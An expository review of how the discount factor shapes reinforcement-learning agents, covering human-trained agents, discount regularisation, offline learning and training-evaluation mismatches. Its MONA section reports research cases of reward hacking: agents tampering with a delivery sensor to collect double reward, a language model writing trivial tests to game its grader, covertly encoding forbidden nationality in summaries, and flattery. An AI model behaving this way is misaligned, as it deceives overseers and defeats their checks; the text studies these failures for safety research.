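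This result and a rerun of the mountain-car experiment as a continuing task both weaken the 2012 paper's suggestion that γ = 0 may generally be best. The continuing version did better than the original at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per episode at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. Its best average result was at γ = 0.7, even though the reward models came from people who had trained agents with γ = 0, but the 8.4-step advantage over γ = 0 was not significant (p = 0.246). Performance was still poor above γ = 0.9.

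### When the agent cannot plan everything

The robots on the grid could recalculate the value of every square between moves, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone tried a more realistic program that planned only outward from the robot's current square. At γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, robots using it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for robots using the original program, and far fewer of them reached the goal ten times (p = 0.0001).

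Generous feedback is probably responsible here too. All values start at zero, so places where the robot has collected praise look better than places it has never considered. The robot keeps returning to the praised places, and the trainer has no chance to give feedback near the goal. With this program, continuing and episodic versions had similar success rates.

The last of the six experiments added a failure square closer to the start than the goal, so trainers could no longer succeed by punishing everything. With the original program at γ = 0.99, the continuing version again did much better than the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times). In the episodic version, however, the program with limited planning did better than the one that planned well (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone suspect that the program with limited planning was less able to find the positive circuits. A designer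 who sees good behaviour at a high γ may therefore have an agent that has not yet found such a circuit, and a better learning algorithm could make its behaviour worse.

They conclude that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either use a low γ or treat the task as continuing. They recommend the low γ for practical applications and far-sighted learning only for research. Their experiments support the warning about high discount factors in episodic tasks much better than they support any particular low value. The grid had only 30 squares, the groups were small, and different instructions or a different scale for the keys could change how often positive circuits occur.

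### Replacing foresight with approval

Near-sighted agents can follow a 19-move route because a person judges each move and supplies the foresight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this division of labour to prevent an agent from learning a multi-step plan that earns a high reward but that its designers would reject if they understood it.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximizes only what it receives for its next step, as it would with γ = 0. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, adds an approval score A for how useful the step looks for the future. The two training objectives are

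ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + A₁.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, and each step gives a reward of −0.01. The next reward is the same in every direction, so with γ = 0 and no approval from an overseer, the agent has no reason to prefer any direction. If the overseer scores each step by the total reward still to come after it, a step towards the goal scores about 0.96 and a step away about 0.94, so the agent moves towards the goal.

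The overseer must base approval of a step on a prediction, not on what happens afterward. The first step of a harmful plan then gets extra reward only if the overseer thinks that step is a good idea. In ordinary training, the same step can get credit for everything that follows, even if nobody understands why it worked.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future return of an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If approval equals the best possible future return, the agent's policy is optimal. But both results measure success by the designer's reward. If that reward contains an exploitable mistake, the "best possible" approval will lead the agent to exploit it. The safeguard depends on both a short horizon and an overseer who scores steps by what people want.

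### Three regimes as the horizon grows

Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a simulated task on a 4×4 grid. The agent was supposed to deliver one of two boxes, and a sensor ended the episode when it detected the delivery. By interfering with the sensor first, the agent could deliver both boxes and collect the reward twice. Each delivery earned 1, each step cost 0.01, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. Two deliveries therefore earned at least 1.5, more than the intended single delivery, which earned less than 1.

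The horizon here was a fixed number of steps, with no discounting within it. For example, suppose the intended delivery takes 5 steps, while interfering first leads to deliveries at steps 12 and 18. With a horizon below 5 steps and no approval, the agent's calculation includes no delivery, so the agent fails the task. With a horizon of 5 to 17 steps, the calculation includes at most one delivery on either route, and the intended route is better because it is shorter. From 18 steps on, the calculation includes both deliveries, and interfering is better.

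The agents in the experiment went through the same sequence of failure, then intended behaviour, then unwanted behaviour. With accurate approval, the failures disappeared, and even an agent with a one-step horizon behaved as intended. Unwanted behaviour still became more likely as the horizon grew.

The middle regime resembles the window of discount factors for a distant task, but a discount factor doesn't cut rewards off completely. In the illustration, ignoring the small step costs, interference is better when γ⁷ + γ¹³ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.93. If the second delivery were worth 10, that threshold would drop to about 0.82. With a fixed horizon of 17 steps, the size of the second reward wouldn't matter.

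To imitate an imperfect overseer, the researchers added random noise to the approval scores. With noisier approval, short-sighted agents failed more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task. This may be because scores for neighbouring positions differed by only 0.02 in the earlier example, so even modest noise can reverse their order, whereas a longer horizon brings the actual reward of 1 into the calculation. Even with very noisy approval, agents mostly behaved as intended at some horizons. Agents without any approval also needed a longer horizon to succeed, but they misbehaved less than agents with very noisy approval.

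When Farquhar and colleagues made the interference take more steps, longer horizons became safe. But in a real task, the designer doesn't know how many steps an unwanted plan would take, so they can't determine a safe horizon this way.

Another experiment tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. Training started from a neural network that already exploited the sensor every time, and MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The short horizon removed the agent's reason for interfering with the sensor, even though the agent already knew how.

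A shorter horizon doesn't always mean less reward or less risk. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent can also take the first steps of a long exploit because they happen to bring reward soon, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. For this reason, the paper gives no general guarantee that a short horizon rules out long exploits.

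*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a similar sequence in agents that work through a computer's command line. Short training horizons led agents to give up too early, intermediate ones led them to persist usefully, and very long ones led them to keep acting unnecessarily. But "horizon" there means the length of the training examples, so the similarity is suggestive but provides little evidence about discounting.

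### Two-step tasks with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Ordinary training rewarded the test-writing step when the program later passed the tests, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a better set of tests it had never seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

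In the other task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, although the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Without using nationality, the best possible average score was 0.4. The model scored higher than this with ordinary training, which showed that its summaries were conveying nationality, but stayed at about 0.4 with MONA.

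Both methods received the same rewards in these tasks and differed only in whether the reward for the second step counted towards the first, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well. The grid-world result is a less convincing demonstration of oversight, because the researchers calculated approval from a corrected reward that gave 1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. A designer who had that corrected reward could train on it directly and would not need a short horizon.

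### An extension with learned approval

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked what happens when the approval in the grid world is learned from data. Heath first used the published results to confirm the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA. Ordinary training ended with unwanted behaviour in 91.5 percent of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. This is a check of the original data, not an independent replication, because the figures don't come from new full-length training runs.

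In the new experiments, one simple model estimated the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of unwanted behaviour, and approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent never exploited the sensor, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to misbehave, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learned approval is safe or whether the agents had barely learned anything.

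Heath's second model also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour to recognize it. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to detect such behaviour, and this form of learned approval partly loses that advantage.

### What a short horizon costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA learns good long-term plans only if the overseer can recognize their steps as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer would have scored it badly. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought designers could still detect and fix, but intended it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

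The method also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. A chatbot that gets a higher rating for agreeing with the user receives that rating immediately, so even an agent with γ = 0 will learn to flatter. The designer also partly decides what counts as one step. If a whole software project is a single step, an agent can carry out a long plan within it without looking ahead to later steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

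Overseers may want to improve their approval by checking how things turned out. One experiment on the loan task did this by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using that decision's score as approval. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. The horizon was still one step, but the approval now included the later reward. If approval is based entirely on real outcomes, MONA is effectively ordinary training.

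What a trained model does can also differ from what its training rewards. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Likewise, a model can already be able to plan ahead, or have goals it picked up earlier, and later training with γ = 0 doesn't remove them. Richard Ngo raised this objection to short-sighted training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues accept it and claim only that MONA removes one incentive for harmful plans.

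The designed tasks leave out a more basic difficulty, which is that a recurring side reward is often closer than the task reward. In the sensor task, the unwanted plan takes longer than the intended one, so a horizon can be short enough to exclude the unwanted plan and still include the intended one. In the boat-racing game, the three targets were within easy reach and the finish line was far away, so lowering γ on the game's own score would have left the boat collecting targets. A short horizon would have helped there only if someone had rewarded progress around the course at each step, as the human trainers did for the robot on the grid.

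## Lower discount factors as a guard against error from limited data

An agent judged by its return at γ = 0.99 can sometimes do better if it plans at 0.9. The reward stays the same and, unlike in MONA, no overseer supplies foresight. The lower discount factor helps because an agent that has learned from limited data has an inaccurate picture of its environment, and the errors do more damage over a long horizon. Researchers call this practice discount regularisation. (Regularisation is a general name for restrictions that stop a learner from fitting its data too closely.)

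In an early example, Petrik and Scherrer trained agents to play Tetris by estimating the value of a position from features of the board (*Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, 2008). A cleared line adds the same amount to the score whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. Agents trained with that factor cleared about 4,000 lines per game, while those trained with factors between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared just over 20,000. The lower factors gave the agents a horizon of six to eight pieces, but their games lasted about 50,000 pieces because clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average.

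The errors in this case came from crude value estimates, not a shortage of data. Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into parts due to discounting and approximation, and later work used a similar split. They also found that the standard bounds on approximation error were too loose to explain the improvement. They favor the explanation that Tetris gives a reward only when a line clears, while errors enter at every step, so a lower γ removes more error than reward.

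### How errors build up over the horizon

Suppose an agent can take 20 points now or walk 20 steps to a reward of 100. Each step has a 10 percent chance of ending the run, but the agent's data include no run that ended this way, so it models the walk as safe. At γ = 0.99, the agent values the walk at 82 and chooses it. The true value is about 10, because the chance of surviving all 20 steps is only 12 percent. An agent that plans at γ = 0.9 values the walk at 12 and takes the 20 points, which is the better choice even when judged at 0.99.

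The lower discount factor compensates for a risk missing from the data. If the walk were in fact safe, the same caution would leave the agent 62 points worse off.

Errors can also make a plan look worse than it is, but these usually do less harm. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick one that it has overestimated. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting. A longer horizon makes it worse because errors accumulate over more steps and more policies could have the highest estimate.

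### The planning-loss bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their agent counts how often each action led from one state to another, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for that model at a planning discount γ. The planning loss is how far this policy falls short of the best possible one in the real environment, at the evaluation discount γₑ and from the starting state where the shortfall is largest. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and the agent knows them exactly, then with probability at least 1−δ

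loss ≤ Rmax(γₑ−γ)/[(1−γₑ)(1−γ)] + [2Rmax/(1−γ)²] × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)].

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times each action was observed in each state. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The term before the plus sign limits the loss from short-sightedness. It equals Rmax/(1−γₑ) − Rmax/(1−γ), the difference between the values of a constant stream of maximum rewards at the two discount factors. With an evaluation discount factor of γₑ = 0.99 and a planning discount factor of γ = 0.9, this is 100 − 10 = 90 times Rmax. No policy can earn more than 100 times Rmax, so the bound allows a loss of up to nine-tenths of the highest possible return.

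Losses that large are possible. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the early rewards are worth 5.2 and the later stream 4.8, so the agent takes the early rewards. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so that choice loses 86. But in most tasks the short-sighted and far-sighted choices overlap much more than this.

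The term after the plus sign bounds the loss from estimation. It shrinks as the data grow, and lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides its leading factor by 100. Lowering γ also reduces the number of policies Π that could be optimal. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the transition probabilities are. At a high enough γ, at least A^(S−2) policies could be optimal. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

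Jiang and colleagues prove that Π never falls as γ rises. They take an environment where a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 and slow it down by making the agent stay where it is with probability 10/11 at each step. The same policy is then optimal at γ = 0.99, so raising γ can add candidates but never removes any.

The next table gives both terms for ten states, two actions, Rmax = 1 and 95 percent confidence. It uses the maximum number of policies, 1,024, throughout and assumes 250,000 observations of each action in each state.

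| Planning discount γ | Limit on loss from short-sightedness | Limit on loss from estimation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 26 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

The sum is lowest at an intermediate γ, as the theory predicts, but a quarter of a million observations per action is an unreasonable amount of data for a task this small. Arumugam and colleagues found that, for random tasks of this size, the bound is lowest at an intermediate γ only between about 50,000 and 900,000 observations. With fewer, it is lowest at γ = 0, and with more, at the evaluation discount. They also estimated Π by generating random transition probabilities and found that it rose gradually with γ, to only about 20 at 0.99. Using this smaller number hardly changes the result. The bound explains why a lower γ can help, but a designer can't use it to choose γ.

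### How the best discount factor moves with the data

In experiments the effect appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions. For each task they collected data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each ten steps long, and planned at discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The graph of loss against γ was U-shaped, with high loss both for very short-sighted planning and for planning at the evaluation discount of 0.99. With more data, the lowest loss occurred at a higher γ. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced both results.

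The best γ was surprisingly low, averaging less than 0.65 even with 50 runs. This is largely because each action in these tasks leads at random to one of five states and every state offers some reward, so an early choice has little lasting effect. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) measured how much return short-sighted planning loses in similar random tasks with a perfect model. The average loss was at most about 4 percent of the best return at any discount factor. A low γ would lose much more in a task with a distant goal.

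The same pattern can occur with a perfect model if the agent can't search it fully. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner that simulates sample runs from its current position, on a benchmark where episodes last hundreds of steps. The best planning depth was below 20 steps, and it increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to agents that face a series of related tasks. Data from earlier tasks improve the model of the next one, so the agent can plan further ahead as it sees more tasks.

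Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation. The designer plans with one part of the data at several discount factors, then evaluates each resulting policy at γₑ in a model built from the rest. In their random tasks, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for every amount of data. But a model built from a small validation set is inaccurate too, and it can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

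### A lower discount factor as a penalty on large values

Many agents learn values directly, without building a model. In temporal-difference learning, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) of a state's value after each step, using the reward r and its estimate V(s′) for the next state. The adjustment is proportional to r + γV(s′) − V(s), the gap between what it now expects and what it expected before. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite this gap using the evaluation discount:

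r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s)].

The bracket contains the ordinary adjustment at γₑ, with larger rewards, and an extra term that pulls V(s) towards zero. This term acts as a penalty of (γₑ−γ)/(2γ) times V(s)². Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore the same as keeping 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1, taking steps about 9 percent smaller, and adding a penalty with weight 0.05. If γ is lowered to 0.5 instead, the penalty's weight is 0.49.

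We can check the algebra on a recurring reward of r per step. Multiplying the rewards by 1.1 makes the stream worth 110r at γ = 0.99, and the penalty lowers that estimate to 10r, which is the value of the original stream at γ = 0.9.

This penalty resembles L2 regularisation, a standard technique that discourages large parameters in a model. When the agent stores a separate value for each state and visits all states equally often, the two penalties are the same. Otherwise, the penalty from a lower γ is weaker for states the agent visits less often, and states missing from the data get no penalty.

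Amit and colleagues tested both penalties on 1,000 random 4×4 grids, with an evaluation discount of 0.99. Lowering γ clearly improved value estimates when data were scarce, and L2 regularisation helped about as much. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, which made a short run unrepresentative. (One sentence in the paper's review of earlier work says they help more when the agent moves fast, but the paper's own experiments contradict this.) In simulated robot tasks with neural networks, lower discount factors were generally better when the agent had fewer steps of experience, but the results varied widely between tasks.

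### The problem of uneven data

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* that a lower γ regularises more strongly where data are plentiful, although a designer would want the stronger regularisation where data are scarce. They start from the claim that planning at a lower γ produces the same policy as planning at γₑ in an altered model. At each step in that model, with probability ε = 1 − γ/γₑ, the agent's action has no effect and the agent jumps to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. If γₑ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, ε is 1/11.

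The proof is short. A jump has the same expected value wherever it starts, so the possibility of jumping adds the same constant to every reward. In a run that never ends, a constant doesn't change which policy is best. What remains is the original model with the future weighted by (1−ε)γₑ, which is γ. (If the task has a final state, the jumps must apply there too, so the imagined agent can escape from it.)

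Mixing jumps into the model is equivalent to adding imaginary observations to the data. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of imaginary observations for each action as (γₑ−γ)/γ times the number of real ones, or 10 percent in this example. An action the agent has tried 10 times gets one imaginary observation, and an action it has tried 1,000 times gets 100. Imaginary observations are therefore one-eleventh of the total for both actions, even though the one tried 1,000 times hardly needs correcting and the one tried 10 times may need much more correction.

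The obvious alternative is to add the same number of imaginary observations everywhere, so their influence fades as real data accumulate. Rathnam and colleagues compared the two approaches on three small tasks, using data that were only mildly uneven. Adding equal numbers gave clearly lower losses in two tasks and similar losses in the third. In one of the two, River Swim, an agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against a current to a larger one. Planning there worked even better with the added information that one action usually leads left and the other right, because lowering γ amounts to assuming that all actions have the same chance of jumping to the same places.

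Their own remedy sets ε separately for each action in each state:

ε = K/(K + number of observations).

The formula minimises the expected squared error in the estimated probabilities. K depends on how unpredictable the action is. For an action with two equally likely outcomes among ten states, K is 1.25, so ε is 0.2 with 5 observations and about 0.012 with 100. For an action that always leads to the same state, K is zero and the estimate needs no correction.

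Calculating K requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. If a risky action has succeeded five times out of five, it looks perfectly predictable, and the formula would remove the correction where the agent needs it. Rathnam and colleagues reduce this problem in their simulations by averaging over many models that could have produced the data. The method then came close to the best single setting, or beat it, without tuning. In a simulator of chemotherapy decisions, it also came close to the lowest loss, whereas a badly chosen γ was much worse.

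The remedy works well only for agents that build a model. A version for agents that learn values directly did worse than a single discount factor for all states. Minimising the error in each value separately doesn't preserve the differences between values that the agent's choices depend on.

Other researchers vary the horizon itself from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans less far ahead where that error is large. The method learned significantly more efficiently than the alternatives it was tested against. *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes a discount factor that depends on the state. Rathnam and colleagues warn that their separate settings of ε do not translate into separate discount factors, because the constant in the proof would no longer be the same everywhere.

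This matters when a side reward competes with a task. Suppose the agent knows a nearby loop well and uses γ = 0.99 there, but uses 0.9 along an unfamiliar route to the goal. The loop keeps its full value of 100r, while a task reward 20 steps away loses 88 percent of its value. The agent's uncertainty about the route can therefore lead it to choose the loop, even if it would have chosen the task with a single discount factor of 0.9 or 0.95.

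### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed collection of past experience and can't try anything new. If it overestimates an action that rarely appears in the data, it can't discover the mistake. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such errors can spread as the agent uses some estimates to update others. The usual protection is to keep the agent close to actions found in the data or to lower its estimates for unfamiliar ones.

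In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that if an algorithm already protects against error from limited data, a lower γ helps when the data set is small or covers good behaviour poorly. If the algorithm has no other protection, a lower γ can provide it, as long as the data set is large and has good coverage. They tested both effects on small tasks and on a standard collection of offline data sets.

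The protection comes from the same imagined jumps, but an adversary now chooses where the agent lands. Hu and colleagues show that planning with a discount of (1−ε)γₑ, where γₑ is the evaluation discount, amounts to planning for the worst such case. Their theorem sets ε in proportion to 1/√N for N observations, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, if the right planning discount were 0.9 for 1,000 observations, it would be about 0.945 for 4,000 and 0.981 for 100,000.

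Recent offline work seems to rely more on protections that respond directly to the data. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025), for example, proposes regularisation that adapts to each state, similar to the remedy for uneven data. A lower γ is simpler to apply, but it reduces the weight of every delayed reward, including those that the data support well.

### When the agent cannot see everything

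Lefebvre and Durand argue that a short horizon is also more suitable when the agent sees only part of its situation. They measure loss against a policy that is optimal at the Blackwell discount factor. They bound the loss from short-sightedness in terms of how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state and how much values vary between states. An agent with γ = 0 loses nothing if its actions don't affect the next state.

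An agent that can't tell several states apart has to respond to their average, which tends to reduce both the Blackwell discount factor and the loss from short-sightedness. Lefebvre and Durand saw both tendencies in 10,000 random ten-state tasks when they merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable groups. When all ten states looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. However, these losses are measured against the best policy available to an agent that sees equally little, so they don't include what the agent loses by not seeing more.

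They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with random noise added to the sensor readings. Of the five discount factors they tried, the highest, 0.98, did best without noise. With moderate noise, a lower value could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The agent received 1 point for every step that the pole stayed up, so earning the recurring reward was the task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which a recurring reward competes with a goal.

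### What a lower discount factor does to the ranking of rewards

A designer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to reduce overfitting also cuts the value of receiving a reward r at every step forever from 100r to 20r. Distant task rewards lose value too, so whether the agent becomes more likely to finish the task depends on the size and distance of the task reward. The table shows the greatest distance, in steps, at which finishing is worth more than collecting 1 point per step forever, assuming the agent earns nothing on the way and finishing ends all rewards.

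| Task reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 31 | 21 |
| 200 | 68 | 44 | 28 |
| 500 | 160 | 62 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 229 | 76 | 43 |

With a task reward of 100, lowering γ to 0.95 makes the agent finish tasks up to 31 steps away that it would otherwise ignore. With a task reward of 500, the same change makes it stop pursuing tasks between 63 and 160 steps away. In both cases the lower γ may also reduce errors in the agent's estimates, so whether its behaviour improves or declines, you can't tell from that alone which effect is responsible.

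The statistical argument can't be used to judge which of these changes is desirable, because it assumes that the reward and the evaluation discount are correct. Suppose the task reward is 100 and the goal is 20 steps away. At γ = 0.99, staying to collect the recurring reward is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 82. An agent that plans at 0.95 finishes the task. Under the theory, this is a loss of 18 points due to short-sightedness, but a designer who had included the recurring reward by mistake would consider it a success.

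More data can then undo that success. In this example the agent finishes the task only if γ is between about 0.885 and 0.987. If the designer starts at 0.95 and raises γ with the amount of data according to the 1/√N rule, the planning discount passes 0.987 once the data set is about 180 times larger, and the agent stops finishing the task. Cross-validation would also lead to a higher planning discount, because it scores each policy by the same reward at the evaluation discount and, with an accurate enough model, gives staying the higher score.

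## Training at one discount and judging at another

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks store the agent's policy or value estimates, most researchers train with a discount factor of about 0.99 but report the undiscounted score, which is equivalent to evaluating with a discount factor of 1. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) call what the agent optimises the learning metric and what researchers report the performance metric. Their example of a performance metric comes from the well-known 2015 work on Atari video games, which reported total scores with a limit of five minutes per game. The metric gap is the score an agent loses by perfectly optimising the learning metric instead of the performance metric.

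Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the agent can either collect r = 1 at every step or finish the task immediately for R = 200, which ends the episode. In training, with γ = 0.99, collecting is worth about 100, so the agent finishes the task, as the designer wanted. Evaluation without discounting gives that agent 200, but it would give 1,000 to an agent that ignored the task and kept collecting. The ranking reverses because the crossover discount factor, about 0.995, lies between the training and evaluation discounts.

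In this case the mismatch happens to preserve the designer's intent. If the agent has to give up r on the way to the goal, this holds only for goals up to 68 steps away.

The mismatch can work against the designer when the task is more distant. Suppose the goal is 300 steps away and gives R = 1,500, and the agent earns nothing on the way. The table compares setting off at once with never setting off.

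| Task | What the agent does | Return at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points, immediately | Finishes | 200 | 200 |
| | Collects r | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 points, 300 steps away | Finishes | 74 | 1,500 |
| | Collects r | 100 | 1,000 |

In the distant task, finishing scores higher, but an agent trained at γ = 0.99 never sets off. Raising γ above about 0.992 would fix this. In the nearby task, raising γ past 0.995 would stop the agent from finishing.

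Van Seijen and colleagues show that the best training discount for a given score can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They use three small grids, each scored over 12 steps. In the first, the agent has to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and a high γ works best. In the second, it can collect a large object and a small one. With a high γ it goes for the large one first and runs out of time, whereas with a low γ it takes the small one on the way and gets both. In the third, wind can blow the agent into a penalty, and an intermediate γ best balances risk and delay. The policies are exactly optimal at each γ, so learning errors don't affect these results.

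### Losses on both sides of 0.99

In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) measured how the training discount affected performance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward at each step for moving forward and staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps. They trained five agents at each of eight discount factors using the TD3 algorithm and scored them all without discounting. They then repeated the experiment with a substitute reward that the system learned during training.

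| Training discount | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, original reward | 414 | 523 | 678 | 1,912 | 2,656 | 3,190 | 3,120 | 1,474 |
| Average score, learned reward | 801 | 970 | 2,266 | 2,996 | 3,097 | 3,405 | 3,161 | 1,331 |

Tessler and Mannor attribute the lower scores at discount factors below 0.99 to short-sightedness and those above 0.99 to unstable training. At γ = 1, the agent is trained to maximize the same quantity it is scored on, so its low score must be a failure of learning. In Knox and Stone's mountain-car experiment, by contrast, the total reward rose.

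The boundary at 0.99 is less sharp than Tessler and Mannor suggest. The average at 0.995 is 70 points lower, well within the variation between runs, and the large drop occurs somewhere between 0.995 and 1.

### Reward tweaking

The substitute reward is meant to make an agent with a low training discount behave as if it were maximising the undiscounted total. Dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discounting exactly, but at γ = 0.99 this would multiply a reward at step 1,000 by about 23,000. A more moderate substitute adds 1−γ times the best total still obtainable afterwards, which gives the agent some credit now for later rewards, but calculating it requires already knowing the best policy.

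Tessler and Mannor therefore train a separate network to produce the reward. Training compares pairs of stretches from past runs, each up to 100 steps long, and adjusts the network's rewards until the stretch with the higher real total also has the higher discounted total. The agent trains on these rewards while the network is still learning. This takes much more computation but no extra experience.

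The learned reward raised the average score at every discount factor below 1, most at 0.97. At 0.99, the gain of 215 points was smaller than the standard deviation of the original agents' scores (246), so five runs are too few to establish that the gain is real. At γ = 1 there was no discounting to correct, and the learned reward did not help.

They also give a small example in which a low training discount keeps an agent from reaching its goal. The agent moves on a grid and receives −1 for each ordinary step until it reaches the goal, but only −0.5 for each step in a puddle. When γ is below about 0.7, it stays in the puddle and ends with a total of −11 instead of −6.5. One would expect this threshold for an agent two ordinary steps from the goal. Leaving the puddle gives a discounted return of −(1 + γ) and staying gives −0.5/(1−γ), so leaving is better when γ² > 0.5, or γ > 0.707.

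Reward tweaking suits a designer who trusts the total score. It would solve the puddle problem, but it could create a new problem in the task worth 200 points. A perfect substitute reward would rank behaviors by their undiscounted totals, so an agent trained at 0.99 would collect 1 per step and ignore the task. A substitute learned from 100-step stretches might not go that far, because collecting earns at most 100 in such a stretch.

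### Why low discount factors fail in deep networks

Short-sightedness may not be the only reason that low discount factors do badly. Van Seijen and colleagues studied a row of 50 states with a good end on the left and a bad end on the right. Moving left is best at every discount factor, so being short-sighted doesn't change the best move. An agent that stored a separate value for each state learned to move left at every discount factor. When neighbouring states shared parameters, as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain discount factor. The more states shared parameters, the higher this threshold was.

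Van Seijen and colleagues propose that low discount factors perform poorly in training because the action gap varies in size from one state to another. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. Researchers commonly attribute the poor performance to small gaps, but multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the gaps 100 times larger, did not help. Adding 100 to every value, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, did no harm.

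In a simplified version of the row, with a reward of 1 at the left end and no chance events, an agent n steps from the reward gets γⁿ⁻¹ by moving towards it and γⁿ⁺¹ by first taking a step away. The gap between the two is γⁿ⁻¹(1−γ²). Forty steps further from the reward, the gap is 67 percent as large at γ = 0.99, 1.5 percent at 0.9, and about a trillionth at 0.5. Training that minimises squared error may spread the error fairly evenly over the states, so an error too small to affect choices near the reward can hide the gap far away from it.

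To fix this, they have the network learn the logarithm of the value. In the simplified row, the gap between the logarithms is 2 ln(1/γ) in every state. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it from going to minus infinity and sets the smallest value the network can represent accurately. When outcomes are random, the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average, so the method does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale. Negative rewards have no logarithm, so the method learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains.

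Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the method converges to the same values as ordinary Q-learning when it stores a separate value for each state and action. In the 50-state row, it worked at low discount factors even when states shared parameters. They also added it to DQN, a standard deep network for Atari games, and tuned γ on six games, trying values from 0.84 to 0.99. Ordinary DQN did best at 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96. The logarithmic version performed strongly at 0.96 on 55 games, though Van Seijen and colleagues doubt that a smaller metric gap alone explains this. Values of γ as low as 0.1 and 0.5 brought no overall improvement.

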